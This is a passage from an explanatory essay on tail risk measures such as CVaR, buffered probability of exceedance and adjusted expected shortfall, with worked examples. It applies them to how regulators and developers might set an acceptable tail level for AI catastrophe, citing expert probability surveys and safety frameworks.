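To check every tail level when the ten cases are equally likely, the analyst compares the worst loss under each option, then the sum of the worst two, and so on up to the sum of all ten. The insured sums run from 14 to 96 and the uninsured sums from 60 to 100, and the insured sum is lower at each step.

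Every spectral measure is an average of CVaRs, so it favours this insurance. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser favours it too. For such a person, each extra million of loss hurts at least as much as the one before. We can write any such pattern of harm as a sum of terms (X−c)⁺, the part of the loss above c, for different values of c. So if one option has the lower expected loss above c for every c, all these people prefer it.

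By the minimisation formula, if one option's expected loss above c, E[(X−c)⁺], is no higher than another's for every c, its CVaR is no higher at any level. The reverse also holds, because E[(X−c)⁺] is the maximum of (1−α) × (CVaR_α − c) over all levels α. Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, used this kind of duality to prove that one option dominates another exactly when its tail averages are at least as good at every level.

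VaR can contradict dominance. At level 0.8, the company's VaR is 8 without insurance and 14 with it, so a manager minimizing VaR would reject insurance that every risk-averse person should buy.

CVaR at a single level can also lead to a dominated choice, but only through a tie. Saturation produces such ties. At level 0.95, for example, a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe ties with a 6 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that a dominated option may tie for best on a blend of expected value and CVaR. They prove that no dominated option can tie for best on a blend of expected value and Gini's mean difference, which measures the typical gap between two independent draws. A spectral measure whose weights rise strictly all the way to the worst case also rules out such ties.

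Dominance removes the need to choose a level, a spectral weighting or a utility function. It still requires agreement about the losses and their probabilities, and it applies only to people who are averse to risk. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, who underweighted a 50 per cent chance of a loss, need not accept its ranking.

### Where the curves cross

The insurer in this example charges less than the 6.4 million it expects to pay out. If it charged enough to make a profit, the company's expected loss would be higher with insurance than without it, so the curves would cross.

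| Premium | Expected loss with insurance | Levels at which insurance has the lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | all |
| 7 | 10.6 | above 0.09 |
| 10 | 13.6 | above 0.36 |
| 20 | 23.6 | above 0.68 |

Spending to prevent a catastrophe is even less likely to dominate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and has a probability of 10 per cent, and that spending 50 would cut the probability to 6 per cent. The spending raises the worst-case loss from 1,000 to 1,050, because the organisation could pay for prevention and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Any spending that leaves some chance of the full catastrophe raises the worst-case loss in this way, so its curve must end above the curve for not spending.

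| Level | CVaR without prevention | CVaR with prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 650 |
| 0.937 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Reporting that prevention has the lower CVaR at levels between 0.2 and about 0.94 is more useful than reporting only that CVaR at 0.95 is 1,000 without prevention and 1,050 with it. The figures at 0.95 alone would make prevention look like a mistake. With the range, a reader can see that the objection to prevention at 0.95 comes from saturation and disappears at a slightly lower level.

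Reporting the range settles the decision if all the levels people would defend lie on the same side of each switching level. Otherwise it narrows the dispute. In the example, people have to decide only whether their level lies between 0.2 and 0.94, which may be easier than choosing one number. But the range applies only to single levels. A spectral measure that weights levels both inside and outside the range could favour either option, so its user has to calculate the result directly.

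### Fixing the loss instead of the level

Many organisations find it easier to name a loss they could not bear than to choose a confidence level. A bank knows how much capital it has, and an engineer knows what load a bridge can carry. Buffered probability of exceedance starts from such a loss, x, and finds the share of worst cases whose average loss is x. This inverts the CVaR curve, so if CVaR at level α is x, the buffered probability of exceeding x is 1−α. Mafusalov and Uryasev (2018) developed the
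measure in *Buffered probability of exceedance* from an earlier measure of engineering failure.

The company in the ten-case example has a CVaR of 40 at level 0.8, so its buffered probability of exceeding 40 is 20 per cent, while the ordinary probability is 10 per cent. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2019) give a real example in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging*. About 4 per cent of the hurricanes that make landfall in the United States do more than 50 billion dollars of damage, but the worst 10 per cent do 50 billion on average, so the buffered probability is 10 per cent. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) calls the difference between the buffered and ordinary probabilities the probability of near-failure.

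For a two-outcome catastrophe, a tail share s that is larger than p contains the whole catastrophe and has an average loss of pL/s. Setting this equal to x gives

buffered probability = pL/x.

The formula holds when x lies between the expected loss pL and the full loss L. The buffered probability is 1 if x is at or below pL and 0 if x is at or above L.

| Threshold x | Buffered probability without prevention | Buffered probability with prevention |
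|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| 125 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 900 | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.063 |

In the prevention example, a planner who minimises buffered probability would pay for prevention at any threshold above 125 and below 1,000. So people who disagree about whether losses become unbearable at 300 or at 900 would still make the same choice.

A planner should set the threshold clearly below the full loss of 1,000, even though the full loss is the most natural choice. In the last row the threshold is 1,000, and a loss of exactly 1,000 doesn't exceed it, so the buffered probability without prevention drops to zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the usual minimisation formula for buffered probability instead gives the probability of the worst loss, which is 10 per cent here.

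Choosing a threshold implies a level, but the planner learns which one only after comparing the plans. At x = 500, the best plan has a buffered probability of 0.133, and the same plan minimises CVaR at a level of 0.867. At x = 900, the matching level is 0.929. Because of this correspondence, Mafusalov and Uryasev find that minimising buffered probability over a range of thresholds gives the same set of plans as minimising CVaR over a range of levels. A single threshold and a single level chosen separately can still lead to different plans.

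A limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the buffered probability of exceedance. For example, requiring CVaR at level 0.95 to be no more than 500 is the same as requiring the buffered probability of exceeding 500 to be no more than 5 per cent. Either way, someone has to choose both the tail level and the threshold. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* describes the buffered version as arguably more natural where rules already limit the probability of failure.

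With buffered probability, an organisation that has a real breaking point doesn't have to choose a level directly. For a loss without one, such as deaths in a flood, the choice of the threshold x is as open as the choice of level. The formula also fixes the trade-off between severity and rarity. A catastrophe that is ten times worse and ten times rarer than another has the same buffered probability at any x below both losses, so someone who thinks the larger catastrophe deserves extra weight can't express this by moving x.

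### Converting old safety limits

In *How to Supplement the Safety Requirements*, Uryasev and Pertaia (2019) want regulators to add buffered probability to existing safety rules. For example, a nuclear rule might allow a radiation release above a certain amount once in 10,000 years without limiting the size of that release. They believe the Fukushima plant, New Orleans' levees and the space shuttle *Columbia* all met their safety requirements before they failed. They also imagine testing 1,000 ceramic samples, nine of which have no strength. The material can still pass a standard based on the weakest 1 per cent, because only 0.9 per cent of the samples are defective.

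Uryasev and Pertaia set the new limits by multiplying the old probabilities by e (about 2.72), the ratio of buffered to ordinary probability for an exponential loss. A limit of 5 per cent becomes 13.6 per cent. That multiplier is the PELVE of an exponential loss, and converting a limit this way has the same weakness as matching CVaR to an older VaR rule.

Converting the old nuclear rule to buffered probability does usefully tighten the limits on catastrophes. The old rule allowed an accident that released ten times the threshold amount once in 10,000 years. Under the converted rule, its probability would have to be below about one in 37,000 a year, and an accident a hundred times larger than that would have to be a hundred times rarer. The standard's overall strictness still comes from the old rule, and buffered probability only determines how the standard changes with severity.

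### A limit for each part of the tail

Two risks can have the same CVaR at one level but different losses further into the tail. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) gives the example of two normally distributed losses, the first with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the second with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about 1.33 at 0.99, but at 0.9975 the first has a CVaR of 1.39 and the second 1.55.

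One proposal is to set a limit on CVaR at every level, so that the limits form a curve. A position is acceptable if its CVaR curve never rises above the limit curve. If it does, the firm must add capital equal to the largest excess over the limit, which is called the adjusted expected shortfall.

A regulator might set limits at three levels. Suppose a firm's annual loss is $2 billion with a probability of 0.02 per cent, $100 million with a probability of 0.5 per cent, $20 million with a probability of 4 per cent, and otherwise zero.

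| Level | Limit on CVaR | Firm's CVaR | Firm's buffered probability of exceeding the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.6 | 0.995% | passes |
| 0.999 | 500 | 480 | 0.095% | passes |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.042% | fails |

At 0.999, for instance, the worst 0.1 per cent of cases consists of the loss of 2,000 (0.02 per cent) and the loss of 100 (the other 0.08 per cent), so CVaR is (0.0002 × 2,000 + 0.0008 × 100) / 0.001 = 480. The firm fails only at 0.9999, where the tail consists entirely of the loss of 2,000. To pass, it must add 1,000 million in capital or make that loss less likely. The probability would have to fall from one in 5,000 to below about one in 21,000, because even at one in 10,000 the loss would still fill the tail.

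The buffered probabilities in the fourth column give the same result. The firm passes at a given level if the buffered probability is no more than the tail share, which is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent in the three rows.

With a limit curve, a regulator doesn't have to decide how much safety at one level makes up for danger at another. But the regulator must choose several limits instead of one level, and a firm that is slightly over one limit fails even if it is far below the rest. Burzoni and colleagues suggest basing the limits on fractions of a firm's available capital or on particular incidents. For cyber risk, they imagine separate limits for a broken server, the theft of client profiles and the theft of credit card details. They compared an adjusted measure with ordinary CVaR on American share indices from 1999 to 2020. The two measures mostly matched, but the adjusted one was visibly higher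 in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020. They chose the levels and the limit only for illustration.

The highest level with a limit still determines how the rule treats the rarest catastrophes. The three-point curve sets no separate limit beyond 0.9999, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe adds a hundredth of its loss to CVaR at that level. If it were the firm's only risk, the rule would allow a loss of up to 100,000 million.

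Adjusted expected shortfall is also not coherent unless it reduces to CVaR at a single level. If the firm in the example split into two companies, each bearing half of every loss, each company would have CVaRs of 49.8, 240 and 1,000. Both would pass, and the requirement to add 1,000 million would disappear although the total losses had not changed. Burzoni and colleagues show that splitting cannot reduce the total requirement below the expected loss if the limit is zero at level 0. Setting limits as fractions of capital would stop the split from removing the requirement here, since each company would have half the capital and so half the limits.

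### Using an accepted risk as the limit

A regulator can also take the whole limit curve from a risk that people already accept. For example, a new dam would pass if its CVaR were no higher than an existing dam's at every level. This is the dominance test again. Burzoni and colleagues prove that the required capital is the smallest amount that would make every risk-averse person prefer the new position to the benchmark.

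With a benchmark, the regulator doesn't have to choose any level or separate limit. It must still choose the benchmark, and people may tolerate an existing dam only because replacing it would be expensive. The test is also very strict at the top of the curve. If the worst possible flood would do slightly more damage below the new dam than below the old one, the new dam fails the test, even if that flood is a thousand times less likely.

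### Letting the level depend on the loss

Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2012), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, also set a limit for each part of the tail, but on probabilities instead of averages. Their measure replaces the single tail share in VaR with a function of the loss, so that a cautious person accepts larger losses only if they are less likely.

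For example, a schedule might allow losses above 50 million with a probability of up to 1 per cent, losses above 500 million with up to 0.1 per cent, and losses above 1,000 million with up to 0.01 per cent. The firm in the previous example loses more than 50 million with a probability of 0.52 per cent, which is within the first limit, and it meets the second easily. It fails the third because its loss of 2,000 million has a probability of 0.02 per cent.

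If that probability fell to 0.009 per cent, the firm would pass, and it would still pass if the loss were a thousand times larger. Like VaR, the schedule is therefore insensitive to the size of extreme losses beyond its last step. The limit on CVaR at 0.9999 would still reject the firm, whose CVaR at that level would be 1,810 million. Applying this kind of schedule to buffered probabilities avoids the problem and amounts to using a limit curve for CVaR.

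Frittelli and colleagues suggest their measure for someone who is unsure which tail share to use within some range. But its function assigns smaller tail shares to larger losses, so it helps only if the person is unsure how caution should grow with the size of the loss. Two people who want levels of 0.95 and 0.999 for the same loss would still disagree about which function to use.

The measure also breaks the condition that adding a guaranteed loss must raise the risk by exactly that amount. Suppose the level is 0.95 for losses up to 50 and 0.999 for larger ones, and a firm has a VaR of 10 at 0.95 and 45 at 0.999. Its VaR at 0.999 is below 50, so the measure gives 10. A guaranteed extra loss of 10 raises VaR at 0.999 to 55, and the measure jumps from 10 to 55. The jump may be reasonable if 50 is a real breaking point, since the extra loss does bring the firm closer to it, but it has no justification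 if somebody chose 50 only because it was a round number.

### Averaging when people disagree

Suppose a committee cannot agree on a threshold or a limit curve, and five members propose levels of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. They could average the five CVaRs, which gives a coherent measure. They could also take the median level, the mean level, or the geometric mean of the probability multipliers, which is about 33.

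| Member or rule | Value of a 1% catastrophe | Value of a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0.5 | 0.02 L | 0.0002 L |
| Level 0.9 | 0.1 L | 0.001 L |
| Level 0.95 | 0.2 L | 0.002 L |
| Level 0.99 | L | 0.01 L |
| Level 0.999 | L | 0.1 L |
| Average of the five CVaRs | 0.464 L | 0.0226 L |
| Geometric mean of the multipliers | 0.331 L | 0.0033 L |
| Median level, 0.95 | 0.2 L | 0.002 L |
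| Average level, 0.868 | 0.076 L | 0.00076 L |

For the 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, the highest of the four results is about 30 times the lowest. Averaging the CVaRs favours caution, because the most cautious member contributes 88 per cent of the average. Averaging the levels has the opposite effect, giving a level less cautious than four of the five members want.

A committee that averaged its members' CVaRs would pay 0.015 L for complete protection against the rarer catastrophe, although only one member thinks it is worth that much. That member could also gain by exaggerating, since proposing a level of 0.9999 instead of 0.999 would raise the average from 0.0226 L to 0.203 L. The least cautious member could lower the average by only 0.00002 L by moving from 0.5 to 0.

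The median prevents this kind of exaggeration because the result doesn't change when the most cautious member becomes more extreme. But it also ignores how strongly people feel. It would stay at 0.95 whether the two most cautious members wanted 0.951 or 0.9999.

Averaging has an advantage when the catastrophe is more probable. In the prevention example, spending 50 cuts the probability of losing 1,000 from 10 to 6 per cent. This lowers CVaR for the members at 0.5 and 0.9 but raises it by 50 for the other three, whose CVaRs are saturated. The median and a majority vote therefore both reject prevention. The average CVaR, however, falls from 840 to 794, because the reduction of 350 at 0.9 outweighs the three increases of 50. Averaging produces a smoother weighting, so it can reflect a benefit that most of the individual CVaRs miss.

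Averaging the CVaRs is easiest to defend if the members pay for protection themselves, in proportion to what it is worth to them, because the cautious member then pays for most of the extra safety. A public body spends other people's money, so one official's extreme tail level could commit everyone to the cost. The median seems safer there, at least for rare catastrophes, where saturation doesn't distort the members' answers.

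A committee could also vote on each decision instead of on the level. The majority always agrees with the member who holds the median level if there is only one switching level, but may disagree if there are two. For example, plan B has a lower CVaR than plan A in Pflug and Pichler's comparison only at levels from about 0.41 to 0.71. If three members favour levels of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the member at 0.6 prefers plan B but is outvoted by the other two, who prefer plan A.

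None of these rules determines whose level is right. Choosing a rule means deciding how much influence each person should have, and the committee would do well to decide that before anyone knows which decisions the rule will affect. It needs the rule only for decisions whose switching level lies between the lowest and highest levels the members propose. At a premium of 10 million, the switching level for the company's insurance is 0.36, which is outside that range, so all five members would buy it.

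## How could a level for AI catastrophe be justified?

Unlike a bank or a flood authority, a committee choosing a tail level for artificial intelligence (AI) has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate probabilities. The worst AI catastrophes would be permanent, and most of the people at risk have no part in the decisions that expose them.

### What developers and insurers do now

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly set limits on what a system can do, without saying how much harm they would accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call these limits capability thresholds. A system that reaches one triggers extra safeguards. The threshold specifies neither a probability nor a loss, so it has no CVaR level.

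A tail level for AI catastrophe reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. A company that states no tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily examine it.

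In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) want to translate the companies' thresholds into a common unit. For AI misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons, that unit is expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the results for different kinds of attack. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress instead.

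Expected harm is CVaR at level 0. Suppose AI raises the success rate of 10,000 independent attacks from 1 to 2 per cent, and each success costs $1 million. The extra expected harm is $100 million a year. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster has the same expected harm, but CVaR at level 0.95 would be somewhat above $100 million for the attacks and $2 billion for the disaster.

Several researchers have applied tail measures to smaller AI risks:

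- Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, defines expected shortfall for business processes that use AI, such as a chain of forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. The levels 0.95 and 0.99 appear only as examples in the definition of VaR.
- *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) estimates a company's annual loss from a corrupted ranking algorithm at the 0.95 level. It first restricts the simulated losses to those between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a catastrophe with a probability well below 10 per cent would hardly affect the result.
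- *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) uses CVaR to control the average severity of a language model's most harmful outputs.
- Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, cap expected shortfall at the 0.99 level for harm from AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as moving money. They describe all their numbers as illustrative.

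*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) comes closer to justifying a level. It argues that the level is more than a technical setting, and that an insurer should link it to its risk appetite, solvency and underwriting strategy. This makes sense for an insurer's own losses, but an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither the insurer's shareholders nor its customers.

None of these works defends a particular CVaR level for AI catastrophe. A developer, insurer or regulator may have done so elsewhere, but most developers use capability thresholds instead.

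### What the published probabilities imply

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe refer to different outcomes and periods. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly different question, with a mean of 50.5 per cent. That mean was probably higher in part because people worried about AI were more likely to attend.

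*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about less extreme outcomes, such as more than a million deaths. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects the personal estimates of several researchers at AI companies.

| Who estimated | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or similar disempowerment | none stated | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
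| 272 experts, late 2025 | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030, business as usual | over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | next decade | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | extinction | none stated | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

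*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the question from the 2023 survey. Their median was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. According to the paper, the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

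The next table covers probabilities from 0.1 to 10 per cent, to include values that people might accept if they think the published estimates are much too high. Each cell gives CVaR and, in brackets, how much it falls if the probability halves.

| Probability p | Level 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 L (0.0005 L) | 0.01 L (0.005 L) | 0.02 L (0.01 L) | 0.1 L (0.05 L) | L (0.5 L) |
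| 1% | 0.01 L (0.005 L) | 0.1 L (0.05 L) | 0.2 L (0.1 L) | L (0.5 L) | L (0) |
| 5% | 0.05 L (0.025 L) | 0.5 L (0.25 L) | L (0.5 L) | L (0) | L (0) |
| 10% | 0.1 L (0.05 L) | L (0.5 L) | L (0) | L (0) | L (0) |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the researchers' median estimate, halving it lowers the conditional value-at-risk by half of L at level 0.95 and by nothing at 0.99. If the probability is 10 per cent, halving it has no effect even at 0.95, because the measure stays at its maximum of L. A government that accepted the 10 per cent estimate and used level 0.95 would therefore see no improvement in its risk figure even if its safety policies halved the probability of catastrophe.

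Suppose a safety measure costs 2 per cent of L and halves the probability. The level matters most when the danger is small.

| Probability before the measure | Levels at which the measure lowers CVaR |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.975 to 0.9995 |
| 1% | about 0.75 to 0.995 |
| 5% | 0 to about 0.974 |
| 10% | 0 to about 0.949 |

If the danger is 5 or 10 per cent, the measure is worth its cost even at level 0, which is the same as using expected loss. A higher level isn't needed to justify the measure, and too high a level makes it look like a waste. If the danger is 0.1 or 1 per cent, the measure isn't worth its cost under expected loss, and only a fairly high level supports it.

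No single level supports the measure at probabilities of both 0.1 and 10 per cent. A person who thinks these two probabilities are equally likely to be right should average them before calculating CVaR. The average is about 5 per cent, which supports the measure at any level up to about 0.974. Likewise, someone who gives equal credence to every researcher's answer in the 2023 survey should use the mean of 16.2 per cent instead of the median, and CVaR then equals L at every level above about 0.84.

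### A cap on CVaR is a limit on probability

A regulator might avoid the problem of saturation by using CVaR only as a limit. For a two-outcome catastrophe, suppose the regulator requires CVaR at level α to be no more than some amount K, which is smaller than L. CVaR must then be below saturation, so the requirement is pL/(1−α) ≤ K. Rearranging gives

p ≤ K(1−α)/L.

A level of 0.99 with a cap of 0.0001 L allows the catastrophe a probability of up to one in a million. How strict the rule is depends on the cap as well as the level, so the regulator needs to state both.

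| Level | Cap on CVaR | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 L | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.00002 L | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 L | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 L | 1 in 200 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 L | 1 in 2,000 |
| any | L or more | no limit |

A company could announce that it manages catastrophic risk at a level of 0.999 and still accept 500 times as much risk as a competitor that uses expected loss with a strict cap.

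Nagaraj and Lee's model has a cap of this kind. Their AI agent serves customers and might make an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. They cap expected shortfall at the 0.99 level at $2,500 per session, so such transfers can occur in at most one session in 2,000. This is stricter than their separate limit of one in 1,000 on the same event. They prove more generally that a cap on expected shortfall can make a probability limit redundant. A level of 0.95 with a cap of $500 would also have limited these transfers to one session in 2,000.

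The limit also depends on what the regulator counts. At a million sessions a year, a limit of one in 2,000 allows 500 irreversible transfers a year. Nagaraj and Lee raise the same objection to their own limit of one in 1,000, and conclude that the agent's designers must make the dangerous transfer impossible.

Other industries set probability limits directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent in a decade is equivalent to more than 1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. That is over 100 times the regulator's threshold for unacceptable risk, although his estimate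 covers the whole AI industry and the threshold applies to a single plant. People who accept his estimate have a strong case for reducing the danger even if they disagree about the tail level.

A CVaR cap has an advantage over a single probability limit if catastrophes differ in size. If K(1−α) is $100,000, the cap allows a loss of $1 billion with a probability of one in 10,000, or a loss of $100 billion with a probability of one in a million. But a level of 0.99 with a cap of $10 million gives the same limits as a level of 0 with a cap of $100,000. The level has a separate effect only if the total probability of a loss of any size exceeds the tail share, 1−α, because CVaR then leaves out some of the milder losses.

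### What each argument would recommend

If the regulator sets a cap, the choice of level doesn't matter as long as the regulator can defend the resulting probability limit. If the regulator instead compares the costs and benefits of safety measures, the level determines how much a given reduction in risk is worth. In that case, the arguments from finance, costs, attitudes to risk and errors in probability give multipliers from less than 2 to 100.

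| Argument | Multiplier | Level | Most a planner would pay to remove a 0.1% danger | Most a planner would pay to remove a 5% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1 | 0 | 0.001 L | 0.05 L |
| Buchak's limit, under CVaR | 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.0017 L | 0.083 L |
| Cost ratio, with capital costing 4% a year | 25 | 0.96 | 0.025 L | L |
| Basel's rules for trading losses | 40 | 0.975 | 0.04 L | L |
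| Swiss insurance rules | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 L | L |
| True probability could be as high as 10% | 100 or 2 | 0.99 or 0.50 | 0.1 L | 0.1 L |

**Financial precedent.** Under the two financial levels, a planner would accept any loss smaller than L to remove a 5 per cent chance of losing L. If L is human extinction, the planner would accept any disaster that leaves survivors. Banks and insurers don't have to accept such a trade, because they use the levels to decide how much capital to hold, and they keep the capital if nothing goes wrong.

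Nagaraj and Lee explain why nothing can cover much of the harm from AI agents in the way that capital covers financial losses. Money can offset a financial loss because both are measured in the same unit, but there is no agreed way to measure a data leak against an unlawful action. A dollar of capital also covers a dollar of any loss, whereas human review and the ability to undo an action protect against different harms. Most importantly, a later payment can compensate for a financial loss but cannot reverse permanent harm.

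The financial levels are also based on the assumption that somebody can take over when a firm fails. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that ordinary insurance won't cover society-wide AI risks. They suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer for AI developers. These could pay for a large but limited disaster but could not compensate anyone for extinction, so the failure rate that society tolerates among insurers is irrelevant to extinction risk.

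A cost ratio could justify a level, because a unit of unprotected loss can cost much more than its direct damage. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage and erases several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. If the full cost were $3 trillion and an analyst counted only the direct damage, a multiplier of 30 would correct the omission. That multiplier corresponds to a level of about 0.967.

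Setting L at $3 trillion and using level 0 would be clearer, because anyone could then check the estimate of lost output. There is no cost ratio to use for a catastrophe that nobody could absorb at any price.

Buchak's argument fits AI better in one respect, because it concerns people whose attitudes to risk the decision-maker doesn't know. But her limit gives a multiplier of 1.7 only under CVaR. Under proportional hazard it gives about 30 for a 1 per cent danger, so a planner needs a reason to use CVaR. Even a well-justified level would not mean that the people exposed to the danger had consented to it.

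One argument for a level is that the estimated probability of AI catastrophe may be too low. The multiplier is then the largest factor by which the estimate could be too low. People who agree that the true probability could be as high as 10 per cent therefore need different levels if their estimates differ.

| Estimated probability | Highest plausible probability | Multiplier | Level | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
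| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 L |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 L |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 L |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 L |

CVaR is the same in every row because the multiplier replaces each estimate with the highest plausible one. These people would get the same result by using 10 per cent as their estimate and setting the level to 0. They would also have to explain why they plan for the highest plausible probability instead of an average. An estimate that already allows for the chance of being badly wrong, such as the mean of a wide range of expert answers, needs no further correction for error.

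### Why the arguments disagree

The financial rules concern how often a firm may run out of money, a cost ratio concerns the loss from being unprotected, Buchak's limit concerns caution on behalf of others, and the allowance for error concerns the quality of an estimate. Their multipliers differ because they measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

A planner can put the full harm into L and all doubts about the estimate into p, so that the level expresses only an attitude to risk. For example, a planner who raises an estimate of 5 per cent to 10 per cent and then applies a level of 0.40 would pay up to 0.167 L to remove the danger. That is 3.3 times the expected loss under the original estimate, a multiplier far below the financial ones. To justify a much higher multiplier, a planner would have to show that L or p is too low, or defend a stronger aversion to risk.

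A supporter of level 0 might say that even this aversion has no place in public policy, because good and bad luck average out over many decisions, as in Thoma's rescue examples. Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to doubt this for AI: many AI agents run on the same model and can fail together. In their simulation, the expected loss is always $59 per agent, but the reserve needed at the 0.99 level varies. It is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent in a group of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if the group shares a model. Pooling therefore removes more than 90% of the risk when agents fail independently, but only about two-thirds when they share a model.

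### What a proposal would have to state

A reason for choosing a level should rule out other levels. "We want to be cautious" does not, because it would support 0.40, 0.95 and 0.999 equally well. A proposal must also state everything else that could change the answer at the same level. A hypothetical regulator might write the following.

| Item | Hypothetical statement | What could go wrong without it |
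|---|---|---|
| Loss | more than 1 million deaths caused by AI | one person has a serious accident in mind and another has extinction |
| Period | the next five years | people compare an annual risk with the risk over a century |
| Scope | all developers together, including risks that already exist | each developer meets a limit that they jointly exceed |
| Probability | 1%, and plausibly between 0.3% and 3% | the level conceals doubts about the estimate |
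| Level or weighting | CVaR at 0.40 | nobody can reproduce the result |
| Reason | the most cautious attitude considered reasonable for people nobody has consulted | somebody chooses the level to fit the decision |
| Who decided | the legislature, after public consultation | the organisation creating the risk also decides how much is acceptable |
| Range | a safety rule costing 0.002 L and halving the risk is worthwhile at levels from 0.25 to 0.985 | readers think the decision depends on 0.40 |

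The last row covers every probability in the stated range. If the danger is 0.3 per cent, halving it saves 0.0015 L at level 0, which is less than the rule costs. The rule breaks even at level 0.25, and at level 0.40 it is worthwhile because the saving is 0.0025 L. If the danger is 3 per cent, the rule is worthwhile up to a level of about 0.985, where saturation removes the measured benefit. Someone who prefers a level of 0.95 can therefore support the same rule.

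If the rule cost 0.02 L instead, a 1 per cent danger would justify it only at levels above 0.75. The regulator could not raise its level from 0.40 to 0.80 to get the rule approved, because the reason it gave supports only 0.40. It would have to reject the rule or present new evidence about the loss, the probability or people's attitudes to risk.

The definition of the loss needs the most care. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York define catastrophic AI risks as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as an event that kills 50, so treating both as a single loss L would make the calculation almost meaningless. The regulator could use several losses, each with its own probability, but would then have to say how much worse extinction is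 than the deaths of a million people.

Scope matters because developers often assess only the risk that a new system adds. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies measure this added risk against different baselines, including their own previous system and competitors' systems. Suppose the existing probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent and a new system raises it to 5.1 per cent. At level 0.99, CVaR is L with or without the new system, so the release appears to add no risk. If the developer counts only the 0.1 percentage points that its system adds, CVaR is 0.1 L. Both figures are calculated correctly, so a developer could choose whichever suited it.

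Counting only the added risk also lets the total grow unnoticed. Suppose a regulator caps each release's CVaR at 0.2 L, at level 0.99. A system that adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe passes, with a CVaR of 0.1 L. After 20 such releases, the combined chance is about 2 per cent if the risks are independent, and the combined CVaR is L. Ziosi and colleagues describe how absolute risk can rise in this way while every company compares itself with a changing baseline.

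### Do the numbers give false precision?

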